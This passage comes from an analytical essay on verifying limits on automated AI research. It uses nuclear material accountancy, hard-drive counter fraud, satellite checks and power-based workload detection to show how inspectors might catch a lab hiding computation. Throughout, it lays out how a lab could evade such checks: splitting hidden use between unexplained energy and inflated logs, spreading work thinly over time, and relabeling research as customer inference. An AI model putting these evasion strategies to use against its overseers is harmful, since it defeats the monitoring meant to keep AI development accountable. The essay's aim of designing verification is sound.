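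Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, and his draft paper argued for a zero-tolerance policy. But US government auditors at the GAO had also warned, in 1980, that measurement uncertainties at large plants might hide significant diversions of plutonium.

### Honest books or false ones

Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as a game in which a plant's operator picks the way of diverting material that inspectors are least likely to detect. The two basic strategies are to take some material without altering the data and hope the loss looks like measurement error, and to falsify the data so that the material balance closes. The IAEA calls these "diversion into MUF" and "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's measurements and the inspector's.

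Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of material, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, in 60 containers of 10 kg each, but the operator has taken 20 kg. If the operator reports the 580 kg that remain, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. If the operator reports 600 kg, MUF is zero, but the list of containers is false.

The inspector can test for false data by remeasuring a random sample of 12 of the 60 containers. If the operator has emptied two containers, the sample has only a 36% chance of including at least one of them, but an empty container is hard to explain. If the operator has instead taken a third of a kilogram from every container, each one in the sample will be slightly short. Any one shortfall might pass for measurement error, but together the 12 will be short by 4 kg, which suggests a loss of 20 kg across all 60. If each comparison has an independent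 error of 0.15 kg, the standard error of that estimate is only 2.6 kg.

A violator can also combine the strategies, taking 10 kg without hiding the loss and using false data to hide the loss of another 10 kg. MUF is then 10 kg, and the sample indicates about 10 kg of falsification. Each amount may be small enough to pass its own test. The inspector can respond by calculating MUF − D, which corrects the reported balance for the falsification found in the sample. Here D is −10 kg because the false data made MUF smaller, so the corrected loss is 20 kg.

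The table gives the chance of detecting a 20 kg loss if MUF and D each have an independent standard error of 6 kg and the inspector accepts a 5% overall risk of a false alarm:

| How the operator hides 20 kg | Separate tests of MUF and D | One test of MUF − D |
|---|---|---|
| All in MUF | 92% | 76% |
| All in false data | 92% | 76% |
| Half in each | 62% | 76% |

The combined test does worse than separate tests against either pure strategy, but its performance doesn't depend on how the operator mixes the two. Against separate tests, the operator would split evenly between them.

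Avenhaus and colleagues proved that MUF − D is the best test when the operator falsifies all its data by a fixed amount for each class of material. They weren't sure it was best against every strategy, and they saw practical reasons to keep the D and MUF tests separate. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* later found that a third method, based on likelihood ratios, outperformed the separate tests when an operator both diverted material and falsified data.

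The percentages in the table are also based on the assumption that falsification doesn't change the size of the errors. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987) warns that detection probabilities calculated this way can be far too high. If only a few containers are falsified, for example, the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes one.

*Accountancy Verification* (1996), a textbook chapter, raises the possibility of leaving the operator's data out of the decision, since the operator may have falsified it. The inspector would then have to measure everything or accept the larger uncertainty of relying on a sample.

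### The same strategies at a data center

GPU-hours can't be stored, so a balance for computation has no opening or closing stock. The equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) in nuclear accounting is the difference between the metered energy and the energy that the logged jobs should have used.

A lab using the first strategy would leave some research out of the log and rely on the error band to hide the energy it used, while a lab using the second would add false entries to account for that energy. Recomputing a sample of jobs can expose inflated hours, and is the equivalent of remeasuring containers.

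A lab can also mix the strategies. Suppose it hides research that uses 8% of its energy, leaving 4% unexplained and covering the other 4% with inflated entries for customer service. An inspector who allows a 5% error on the meter and a separate 5% error on reruns would pass both results. Adding the unexplained energy to the inflation estimated from the reruns would give a total of 8%.

### How closely honest records agree

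To set the error band, an inspector needs to know how much job logs and meter readings usually differ at an honest site. Large AI labs don't publish the two together, so there is little public evidence. Narrower tests, such as those of Epoch AI's cooling model, don't compare a full job log with a building's meter readings.

Some public supercomputer centers release job records and power readings for research, which makes them a promising source of better evidence. But these centers run many different scientific programs, while a lab may devote most of a building to one training run, so the normal gap between records and readings could be quite different at a lab.

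Some causes of disagreement are predictable. Stalled jobs make the log overstate the work done, and different kinds of work use different amounts of power. Suppose training draws 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator, customer service draws 1.7, and the inspector assumes an average of 1.8. If the lab moves from an even split to 70% training, the true average rises to 1.84, and about 2% of the energy appears unexplained. Like calibration errors, these errors push the balance in one direction for as long as their cause lasts.

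The inspector also has to cut off both records at the same moment. This was difficult at the Tokai reprocessing plant, where the operator had to collect all the inventory data as of a single declared time while material was flowing through the process. At a data center, a 10-minute mismatch between the meter's clock and the scheduler's could change a monthly balance by at most 0.02%, but an hourly one by up to 17%.

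The inspector should also measure an AI lab's measurement errors independently, because a lab that wanted room to cheat would have a reason to overstate them. Ehinger and Johnson call the lack of reliable error figures from the operator a major problem in the monthly accounting at Tokai. In Avenhaus and colleagues' analysis of a uranium plant, the plant's own staff supplied the measurement accuracies, and some still needed experimental confirmation.

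Even an accurate error band can leave a lab more room to hide research than it seems to, because the lab may know the direction of its honest errors better than the inspector does. If stalled jobs normally make the metered energy 3% lower than the log implies, hidden research that used that 3% would make the meter and the log match exactly. Measuring stalled time separately, for instance with meters on the racks, would prevent this.

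### A million accelerators

A lab with a million accelerators has 720 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors allow 5% of them to go unexplained, the lab could use 36 million GPU-hours without raising an alarm. That is equivalent to running 50,000 accelerators all month, or two and a half times the capacity of the imaginary lab with 20,000.

| Share allowed to go unexplained | Fleet of 20,000 accelerators | Fleet of 1,000,000 accelerators |
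|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 accelerators | 50,000 accelerators |
| 1% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 |

The larger fleet has the same problem as Rokkasho. Measurement error grows with the size of the plant or fleet, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb and the amount of computation needed for a given research project don't. The 2 million GPU-hours that the imaginary lab hid were about 14% of its capacity, but they would be 0.28% of the larger fleet's. To detect them with 95% confidence and a 5% false-alarm rate, the inspector would need a standard error below 0.085% of capacity, so even a billing meter accurate to 0.2% wouldn't be good enough.

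Dividing the fleet into separately metered parts would make a violation harder to hide. Nuclear inspectors draw up a separate balance for each defined part of a site, called a material balance area. If the million accelerators were split among 50 buildings, each with 20,000 accelerators and its own meter, hidden work on 2,800 accelerators in one building would again take up 14% of its capacity. To stay within a 5% band, the lab would have to spread that work over at least three buildings. To use the full 50,000 accelerators that the band allows across the fleet, it would need all 50 buildings.

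### Balances every day, and totals over a year

More frequent balances have a similar effect, because less material passes through the plant between balances. At Rokkasho, 1% of a week's throughput is about 1.4 kg, so the detectable loss would be about 4.7 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. However, Lyman points out that a physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week.

Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy, which estimates the material in the process while the plant keeps running. Researchers studied it at Tokai from 1978, but the plant didn't start using it until 1991. The IAEA has since introduced it at a Japanese site with four large plutonium facilities, where ordinary accounting wouldn't give high confidence in timely detection, according to *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014). Thorp's operator had described its own system as fully operational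 before the leak, so having such a system doesn't guarantee that it works.

Data centers have an advantage here because their meters can be read often without stopping the chips. Suppose a lab with a million accelerators uses 100,000 of them for hidden research for one day. That is 10% of the day's capacity but only 0.33% of the month's. With a 5% error band, the hidden use would show up in a daily balance but not in a monthly one.

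The lab could respond by spreading the same work over 30 days, using about 3,300 accelerators at a time. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent a protracted diversion. Daily balances would make it harder to hide a training run that needs many chips at once, but would do little to expose a steady series of small experiments.

To find those, an inspector can add up the gaps over a longer period. Suppose each daily balance has a random error of 2%. The table shows the smallest steady violation that the inspector would have a 95% chance of detecting, with and without an additional calibration error of 0.5%:

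| Length of record | Random error only | With a calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 66,000 accelerators | 68,000 accelerators |
| 30 days | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| 365 days | 3,400 | 17,000 |

If random error were the only error, a year of data would almost let the inspector detect the 3,300 accelerators. But the calibration error doesn't average out, so more readings can't reduce the smallest detectable violation below about 16,000 accelerators. A better meter or a fresh calibration would then be more useful than another year of readings.

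An inspector can also subtract one month's gap from the next. The subtraction cancels any constant calibration error, so a hidden project that began in June might show up as a jump. This wouldn't work if the project was already running at the first reading, since the baseline would include it.

Long-run totals can also reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. By 2003, the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the estimates for the incoming fuel implied. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding, which left 59 kg. Lyman doubted that anyone could know those figures so precisely. More detailed records can help settle such questions. At a small German reprocessing plant, inspectors kept readings from 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson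 note that the data came from the operator, but that falsifying the data consistently across several recorders by hand would have taken great effort.

### Whether a small hidden share matters

One could reply that a small hidden share is acceptable because an agreement is meant to slow research. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66% of its computation to improve its models. If an agreement reduced this to a declared 15%, plus 5% hidden from inspectors, the total would still fall by more than two-thirds. Their estimate of a 6% error under pressure is consistent with this argument.

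However, what a lab learns from hidden research can also improve its permitted work. Suppose the hidden 5% leads to a method that does the same work with 10% less computation. Using it for the other 95% would free 9.5% of the fleet, almost twice what the research used, and the savings would continue every month. The article in War on the Rocks points out that more efficient algorithms change how much capability a lab can get from a given amount of computation. Results from small experiments don't always hold for large models, so the gain could be much smaller. But an agreement on automated research exists because people fear that such gains will compound, so its inspectors can't assume they won't.

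The reply is also stronger for small fleets than for large ones. At the imaginary lab, 5% of the fleet is 1,000 accelerators, which limits what the lab could try. In the larger fleet, 5% is 50,000 accelerators, enough for 50 projects of that size at once.

The IAEA could judge its accounting against a fixed 8 kg because physics puts a rough lower limit on the plutonium in a bomb. Automated research has no such obvious threshold, so negotiators would have to choose one, partly on political grounds. A number of accelerators or GPU-hours would make more sense than a percentage. If negotiators would tolerate at most 3,000 accelerators doing hidden research, the unexplained share could be as high as 15% at the imaginary lab, but only 0.3% in a fleet of a million.

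## Cases in which physical measurements were set against suspect records

Apart from the staged servers, most of the forgeries discussed so far have been invented. Five real cases from other fields test the same reasoning:

| Case | Suspect record | What someone compared it with | Who controlled the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | The declared history of its plutonium | Isotopes in samples of plutonium and waste | The IAEA and its laboratories |
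| Hard drives, 2025 | The hour counter in used drives sold as new | A second log in the same drive | Whoever held the drive |
| Chinese coal plants, from 2014 | Readings from the plants' own smokestack monitors | Sulfur dioxide seen by satellite | Satellite operators |
| Factories in Gujarat, India | Auditors' pollution reports | Repeat measurements | People the factories didn't pay |
| Economic growth in autocracies | Official growth figures | Night-time light seen by satellite | Satellite operators |

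The evidence from the hard drives is much stronger than the evidence from the two satellite comparisons. Someone certainly reset the drives' hour counters, but the satellite comparisons are statistical and don't prove that any particular plant or government lied.

### Plutonium that showed its age

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. North Korean officials said that a plant at Yongbyon had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in the spring of 1990.

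The declared quantities were consistent with each other. The rods reportedly contained about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the plant recovered about 90 and lost the rest in waste and equipment (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*). Albright estimates that 130 grams would have taken about 70 rods, a plausible number to have been damaged.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also took wipe samples from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analyzed the samples.

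One test measured the plutonium's age. Freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. The ratio of the two therefore shows how many years, t, have passed since the purification:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 ≈ 2<sup>t/14</sup> − 1

There are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241 one year after purification, about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. If North Korea had purified plutonium only in the spring of 1990, the samples from 1992 should all have been close to the two-year value. Instead, their ratios indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Americium left behind by poor purification can make plutonium look older than it is, but that wouldn't explain material that seemed to date from 1991.

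A second test compared the plutonium product with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium is plutonium-240. In Albright's figures, the plutonium-240 share rises from about 2.4% to 4.3% when the irradiation roughly doubles. Product and waste from the same rods should have the same share, but the share in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the declared product. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

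North Korea could have rewritten the dates in every logbook at the plant without changing any of these ratios. It may also not have expected anyone to measure them. Albright notes in *Presentations by David Albright* that the IAEA used methods of analysis it had not used before. If North Korea prepared its declaration to pass the checks it knew about, it would have concentrated on the quantities.

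North Korea denied that the declaration was false. It said the waste had become mixed with waste from a 1975 experiment, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. It provided few operating records to support this. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these replies could explain a few of the inconsistencies but not all of them, least of all the glove box measurements.

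### Why nobody could tell grams from kilograms

An isotope ratio is the same in a gram of plutonium as in a kilogram, so the samples could show that North Korea's declaration was probably incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) concluded that North Korea might have additional plutonium amounting to "grams or kilograms". The extra material would be at most a few tens of grams if it came from a small research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the main reactor at Yongbyon.

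Albright tried to narrow this down from the main reactor's operating history. An American official told him that the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Judging by similar British reactors, that was long enough to unload about half the core, or 25 tonnes of fuel containing about 7 kilograms of plutonium. With a second unloading machine, North Korea could have removed all 50 tonnes, containing about 14 kilograms.

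Waste could have helped settle whether North Korea had separated grams or kilograms of plutonium, since separating kilograms leaves far more of it. Satellite photographs taken over many years showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. One was a building with two stories in early photographs, but later ones showed earth piled around the lower story, leaving only the upper one visible. Inspectors who visited the building in September 1992 saw no sign of a basement and learned about the lower story only afterward. North Korea then refused to let them return, calling both places military sites.

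The early photographs had the same effect as a commitment. They showed the site before North Korea had reason to change its appearance, and outsiders held them, so later landscaping could not alter that record.

The reactor's fuel, about 7,700 rods, was another source of evidence. North Korea claimed that nearly all of the rods had been in the reactor since it started in 1986. The IAEA wanted to test this by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions, because rods near the center receive several times as much irradiation as those at the edge. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the core without the measures the IAEA had asked for, and finished most of the work in less than a month. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later from a storage pond, but by then nobody could have told which part of the reactor each rod had come from.

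North Korea had made it impossible to tell which position each fuel rod had occupied in the reactor, a loss that the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) described as irreversible. The rods still existed, and the isotopes in each one still reflected how much irradiation it had received, but measuring them would have meant little without knowing the rods' positions. A data center could lose evidence in a similar way if a lab rearranged its servers before anyone had recorded which meter was connected to which rack.

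A decade after the declaration, the IAEA still couldn't verify it, according to its later *Report by the Director General* on the same agreement.

### Uranium on the paperwork

According to the U.S. State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008), North Korea gave an American delegation about 18,000 pages of documents on May 8, 2008, and described them as operating records for the reactor and the plutonium plant. The Arms Control Association listed daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986. Analysts wanted to use them to check how much plutonium the country had made.

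Christian Today's *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan* relayed a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that there were traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages themselves. Highly enriched uranium offers a second route to a bomb. Nikitin (2012), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*, also cites the Post's report and adds that North Korea's declaration that June came with a letter denying that it had a highly enriched uranium program.

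Whoever prepared the records may have checked every plutonium figure in them, and the traces didn't contradict any particular entry. But the traces suggested that the pages had been near enriched uranium, which came from a different activity, or near people or objects that carried it.

The traces don't show when or where they got onto the paper. A year earlier, American scientists had found enriched uranium on aluminum tubes from North Korea, and Nikitin reports that it might already have been on the tubes when the country received them. The same could be true of the paper. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which it said would make reactor fuel. That makes past enrichment work more plausible, but it doesn't show where the 2008 traces came from.

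### Two logs in one hard drive

In January 2025 the German technology publication Heise reported that customers who had ordered new Seagate hard drives had received used ones. At least fifty readers had come forward by the end of the month, according to gHacks' *How to verify Seagate hard drives running hours after used-sold-as-new scandal* (2025). Some drives had been in use for three years or more, with tens of thousands of running hours. Some of the retailers were official Seagate partners.

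Hard drives keep health statistics called SMART values, which include hours of operation. Fraudsters had reset these values on used Seagate drives, so the drives looked new to the software that buyers normally use. But Seagate's server drives also record their running time in a second log, called FARM. According to Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*, Seagate confirmed that SMART values can be reset and that the FARM hours were probably correct. Buyers could then compare the two. A drive that had run continuously for three years should show about 26,000 hours in FARM, even if its SMART value was near zero.

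Heise's *Hard disk fraud*, which put the number of affected readers at almost 200, reported that fraudsters "cannot (yet?)" reset the FARM values. Heise's later *Even more sophisticated* reported drives, starting with 20-terabyte models, on which someone had altered the FARM hours as well, so the two totals no longer contradicted each other. A more detailed entry, the running time of the individual heads that read and write data, still revealed the tampering.

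Seagate told Heise that the FARM log draws on several internal logs and that clearing one of them affects it, so it was not an independent measurement. Both hour counts were also stored on the drive whose history was in question. The FARM log was useful as long as the fraudsters ignored it or couldn't change it, and nothing physical guaranteed either condition. The same applies to the counters inside an accelerator.

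Evidence outside the drive's electronics was harder to falsify. Some readers noticed signs of wear. Heise also advised buyers to scan the label and to look more closely at any drive made more than six months before they bought it. The code on a genuine label opens Seagate's warranty page with the serial number filled in, whereas buyers who scanned a counterfeit had to type the number themselves. However, it is hard to estimate hours of use from wear, and an old drive may have sat unused on a shelf for a year.

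Even the heads' running time could mislead an honest buyer. A common tool had a bug that made it display this time in seconds, where users expected hours. For a head with 19 hours of use, it would have displayed 68,400, which a buyer could have read as almost eight years.

It is still unknown who altered the drives or how the drives reached official dealers. We also can't estimate from the 200 cases what share of drives was affected, because those cases came from readers who checked their drives and wrote in.

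### What forgers learn from a published check

Publishing the comparison of SMART with FARM helped buyers, but it also showed fraudsters which number to change next. The change came after the articles, but fraudsters could have worked it out from returned drives instead. Either way, the check became much less useful during the same scandal.

Other checks remain more useful after forgers learn about them. The americium test has been public knowledge for decades, but forgers can't change the rate at which plutonium-241 decays. A government can avoid the test by refusing samples, as North Korea refused access to the suspected waste sites, but inspectors can see and report a refusal. By contrast, a forger who learns of a check on an editable record can change the record to pass it without being noticed.

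Labs and governments would negotiate the inspection procedures for an AI agreement, so the labs would know them. A comparison that depends on the lab not having thought of it may succeed once. Random sampling is more reliable, and so are measurements that a lab could match only by changing what its chips do.

Inspectors may still benefit from keeping new methods of analysis to themselves for a while. If they store samples, readings or hashes now, they can later apply a method that nobody had in mind when the lab wrote the record. A forger would have had to anticipate that method to defeat it. This works only if the inspectors hold the stored material and the lab agreed to its collection.

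### Smokestack monitors and the view from space

The company that runs a power plant usually keeps the monitor that is supposed to check its emissions. China required coal plants to meet tighter limits on sulfur dioxide by July 2014. The plants measured the gas with continuous monitoring systems, which take frequent readings in the smokestack.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared SO2 readings from monitors in the plants' stacks with satellite measurements. The monitors showed a 13.9% fall in concentrations after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards. The satellites also showed a decline, but on average it was only about half as large.

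That difference alone is weak evidence of cheating. A monitor measures the gas in one chimney, while a satellite measures all the sulfur dioxide over an area, including what comes from steelworks and home heating. If power plants produced half the gas in a region and cut their emissions by 14%, and nothing else changed, the satellite reading should fall by 7%, half the drop at the plants, even if every monitor were accurate. A plant can also reduce the concentration in its exhaust but run for more hours, so that its total emissions barely change.

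The variation between areas is more suspicious. Karplus and colleagues found that the two measurements agreed less where the limits had tightened most. Compliance probably cost the most there, so plants had the most to gain from false readings. But there could be an innocent explanation if governments imposed the strictest limits in heavily industrial areas. Power plants may have produced a smaller share of the pollution there, so the satellites would have detected less of any real improvement. It is also hard to tell from the comparison which monitors were wrong, because one satellite reading covers many sources.

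In this case the suspect record was itself a physical measurement. Sulfur dioxide in the stack affects the sensor whatever the owner wants, so the readings seem to meet the first condition for a physically anchored record. But the company that runs a monitor normally calibrates it, repairs it and passes on the data, and a false figure could enter at any of those stages, however good the sensor is. For the same reason, a lab's own rack sensors are weaker evidence than their specifications suggest. An inspector needs at least occasional readings from an instrument that the lab doesn't run.

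### When the factory pays the auditor

An outsider's measurement may not help if the outsider depends on the company. In Gujarat, a state in western India, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested a different system, which assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central source and checked their work by measuring the pollution again.

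Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. They had matched their reports to the limit the regulator would check them against, but anyone could measure the pollution again and find the discrepancy.

The concentration of results just below the limit was itself a warning sign, because emissions from many different plants should vary widely, with some far below the limit and some above it. Each report alone would look like an ordinary pass, but a chart of all the reports would show the pattern. An inspector could look for the same pattern in the research totals reported by several labs under the same cap. Honest labs might also aim for just under the cap, so the pattern would be a reason to investigate rather than proof.

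Pollution varies from day to day, so one higher repeat measurement doesn't prove that the first was false. Many higher repeats are more convincing, because if the first measurements were honest, repeats should be higher about as often as lower. In an invented sample of 20 plants, chance alone would produce 18 or more higher readings only about once in 5,000 attempts.

Under the new system, which changed who the auditors answered to and whether anyone checked them, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution. These improvements did not require a better method of measuring pollution. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective.

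Both VCAD and the White House accord rely on outside auditors, so it matters who selects and pays them. The Gujarat results suggest that a lab shouldn't do either, and that someone should repeat part of the auditor's work. But the experiment changed several things together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed, and two years may be too short for companies to find ways around a new system. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a finished computation, because an auditor can return to a factory and take another sample, but can rerun a job only if the lab has kept everything required to do so.

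### Reported growth and light at night

Governments compile their own economic statistics, and nobody can measure a whole economy again to check them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used an indirect measurement, the light that satellites record at night. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's research summary of the same title, this light increases with economic activity but is largely immune to manipulation.

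The method depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP grows when light grows by 1%. Call the true value β, and assume that it is the same in democracies and autocracies. If democracies report their growth honestly and autocracies exaggerate theirs by a share σ, then

measured elasticity in autocracies = (1 + σ) × β.

With an invented β of 0.3, a 10% increase in light should go with 3% growth. If autocracies with the same increase in light report average growth of 4.05%, σ is 35%.

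Martinez found an exaggeration of about that size. The 35% is a share of the growth rate, so an autocracy that really grew by 4% would report about 5.4%. After ten such years, its reported economy would be about 14% larger than its real one.

Martinez's result could also have an innocent cause. GDP and light may be related differently in autocracies because their economies depend on different industries or their electricity networks are at a different stage of development. An April 2018 draft of Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* reports that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization and electrification don't explain the gap. It also reports a larger gap when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for some foreign aid. A fixed difference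 between economies wouldn't obviously produce that timing.

Chan, also using night-time light, found that democracies overstate their growth too, and that support for the government rises afterwards. If so, the 35% gap Martinez measured between autocracies and democracies is smaller than the autocracies' full overstatement. If democracies inflated their growth by 10%, for example, the same gap would mean that autocracies inflated theirs by about 49%.

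Night-time light is also a crude measure of an economy. A better harvest or a new software company may add a lot to GDP but hardly any light, and some satellite sensors can't detect increases over city centers that are already very bright. These errors matter less when averaging over many countries than when judging one. If an autocracy reports more growth than its light suggests, its government may be lying, or an industry that works by day may be expanding.

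An inspector who used an industry average to convert a lab's power use into computation would face the same problem. If all labs exaggerated, comparing one with the average wouldn't reveal it, and a single lab that differed from it might just be more efficient.

The case also shows how much forgery can depend on the people who keep records. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. A government that can punish honest statisticians has much less reason than a company to fear that an accomplice will talk, so it may find forgery far easier even when many people are involved.

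### Forgeries that nobody found

We know about these cases because someone noticed that a measurement disagreed with a record. A forgery that matched everything would look like honest records, so it wouldn't appear in a list like this.

Known cases include only the forgeries that were caught, which makes physical measurements look more reliable than they may be. If inspectors caught only the ten forgeries out of 100 that overlooked some physical quantity, every known case would be a success for physical measurement, although the other 90 forgeries had succeeded. Forgers may also seem to match only the records they expect someone to compare, because those who overlooked nothing are missing from the evidence.

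Studies that cover a whole group have less of this problem than investigations that begin with a suspicion. Remeasurement in Gujarat could expose false reports from auditors nobody had suspected. The satellite studies also covered plants and countries in general, but would miss a plant whose false readings happened to match the satellite's, or a government that exaggerated only as much as other governments.

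A trial with planted errors, like the one that could test VCAD's 6% estimate, would give better evidence because it would also count the errors that inspectors missed. It could still overstate how well inspections work if the people planting the errors were less skilled or less motivated than a lab that was hiding something.

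## The weakest link: what a computation was for

The suspect records in those five cases all described something that outsiders could measure in another way, such as plutonium, hours of use or sulfur dioxide. The purpose of a computation leaves much less to measure. Under a limit on automated AI research, the purpose label is therefore likely to be the cheapest record to falsify. The argument for this has four steps:

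1. Physical records limit how much computation a lab could have run.
2. The restriction concerns what the computation was for.
3. Permitted and restricted work can look physically alike.
4. So the cheapest consistent forgery changes the purpose label and little else.

The small lab with 1,000 accelerators fits this pattern, because its physical records still agreed with the log after it relabeled research as customer service. But the third step was an assumption in that example, which gave both kinds of work the same power draw.

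The first step is fairly secure. United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists quantifiability among the properties that make computation suitable for verification. Power readings alone are a weak limit, however, and Kimpson and colleagues calculated how weak. They assumed that the declared work really ran, then asked how much hidden work an inspector still couldn't exclude:

hidden operations ≤ (D × s + U) / c

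Here D is the number of declared operations, and s is the difference between the most and least energy each could have used. U is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, and c is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose a lab declares 100 operations that could each have used between 1 and 1.3 units of energy, with U = 5 and c = 0.7. The inspector must then allow for up to (100 × 0.3 + 5) / 0.7 = 50 hidden operations, if the machine had time to run them.

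In measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, the worst-case amount of hidden work was 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. It fell to about 6% when the inspector could rerun the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted several other restrictions. A limit set in GPU-hours is easier to check than one set in operations, because it depends only on the number of chips and how long they ran.

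### One agent, two possible purposes

The third step is most plausible for research that AI agents do by inference. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a data-processing program is slow. The agent reads the code, makes a change, runs a test, reads the result and tries again. A software company might have paid for this work, or the lab might need the program to prepare training data for its next model. The model, the chips and the pattern of computation could be the same in both cases.

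A customer's request and a researcher's request could even run on the same chip at the same time, because systems that serve language models add requests to a batch and remove them at every step, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explains. A meter on that chip would measure their combined power.

Cankaya thinks the hardest kind of violation to detect is a lab secretly running permitted models for forbidden uses. He argues that a system that could catch this by rerunning work could also catch secret training and the use of unapproved models.

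Besides agents that write code, Dean and Larsen count evaluations and reinforcement learning rollouts as internal inference. In a rollout, a model attempts a task, and the lab uses the result to train it. The attempt is inference, even though its only purpose is to improve the model.

Some research would look different from customer service. People usually send fewer requests at night, while agents can work around the clock, so an inspector might ask a lab why computation it labeled customer service used as much power at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. But there could be a legitimate explanation if the lab has customers in every time zone or business customers who run large jobs overnight. The comparison is least useful when customers also use coding agents, because their work most closely resembles the lab's own.

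### What power and chip readings can distinguish

Researchers tried to recognize programs by their power use well before today's language models. Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert (2020, *Catch Me If You Can*) put a sensor on the power supply of one rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran each of 12 benchmark programs 50 times on the same input. They wanted to help administrators notice misuse, such as a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a National Science Foundation supercomputer. Job logs were often little help, because they might record only a program's name, which could be as uninformative as "a.out".

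Their method could often identify which program was running, but not why someone had run it. A physicist might use the same program for a publicly funded project and for a private client, and the power readings would match.

Studies from 2026 mostly try to distinguish training from inference. Training is harder to hide because it includes physical steps that inference doesn't. After the model processes some data, the chips have to calculate how each weight should change and then update it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, estimate that training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. They took nine readings a second from the counters built into NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature and memory use.

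Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, so that an inspector wouldn't have to trust the chip's own counters. The weight update was the most recognizable part of training. At the scale of a whole building, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for the cycle of a large training run, in which thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second.

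In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector on recordings of the work that the operator had declared, without any examples of forbidden work. The detector flags anything that looks different from those recordings.

| Study | What it measured | Data | Main result | Did the operator cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Power of one rack | 12 programs, 50 runs each | Up to 97% of identifications of a program were correct | Yes |
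| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chips | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | Partly: 421 runs were disguised training, but nobody tampered with the counters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one GPU | 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and other work apart | Yes, for this result |
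| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Power of a data center | Simulated five-minute recordings | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | Yes, for this result |
| Kimpson | Current into one GPU | 23.4 hours with one small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of training | No, but the disguises didn't adapt to the detector |

High accuracy in a cooperative test may not hold against an operator who wants to mislead the inspector.

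For a limit on research, the categories a detector can distinguish matter more than its accuracy. None of these studies tried to distinguish inference for research from inference for customers. Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs included chat models, image classification and speech transcription, and their detector grouped them all into one class. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested probes meant to work even when inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer around it, but those probes indicate how heavily a chip is being used and don't identify the purpose of the computation.

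Kimpson's method checks whether a lab's work matches its declaration. If a lab declares that it serves a certain model to customers, the reference recording will contain that model reading prompts and writing replies. An agent doing research with the same model would do the same, so its work would probably match despite its different purpose, though nobody has tested this. An alarm wouldn't reveal the purpose either, since ordinary non-AI programs set off the detector as reliably as training did.

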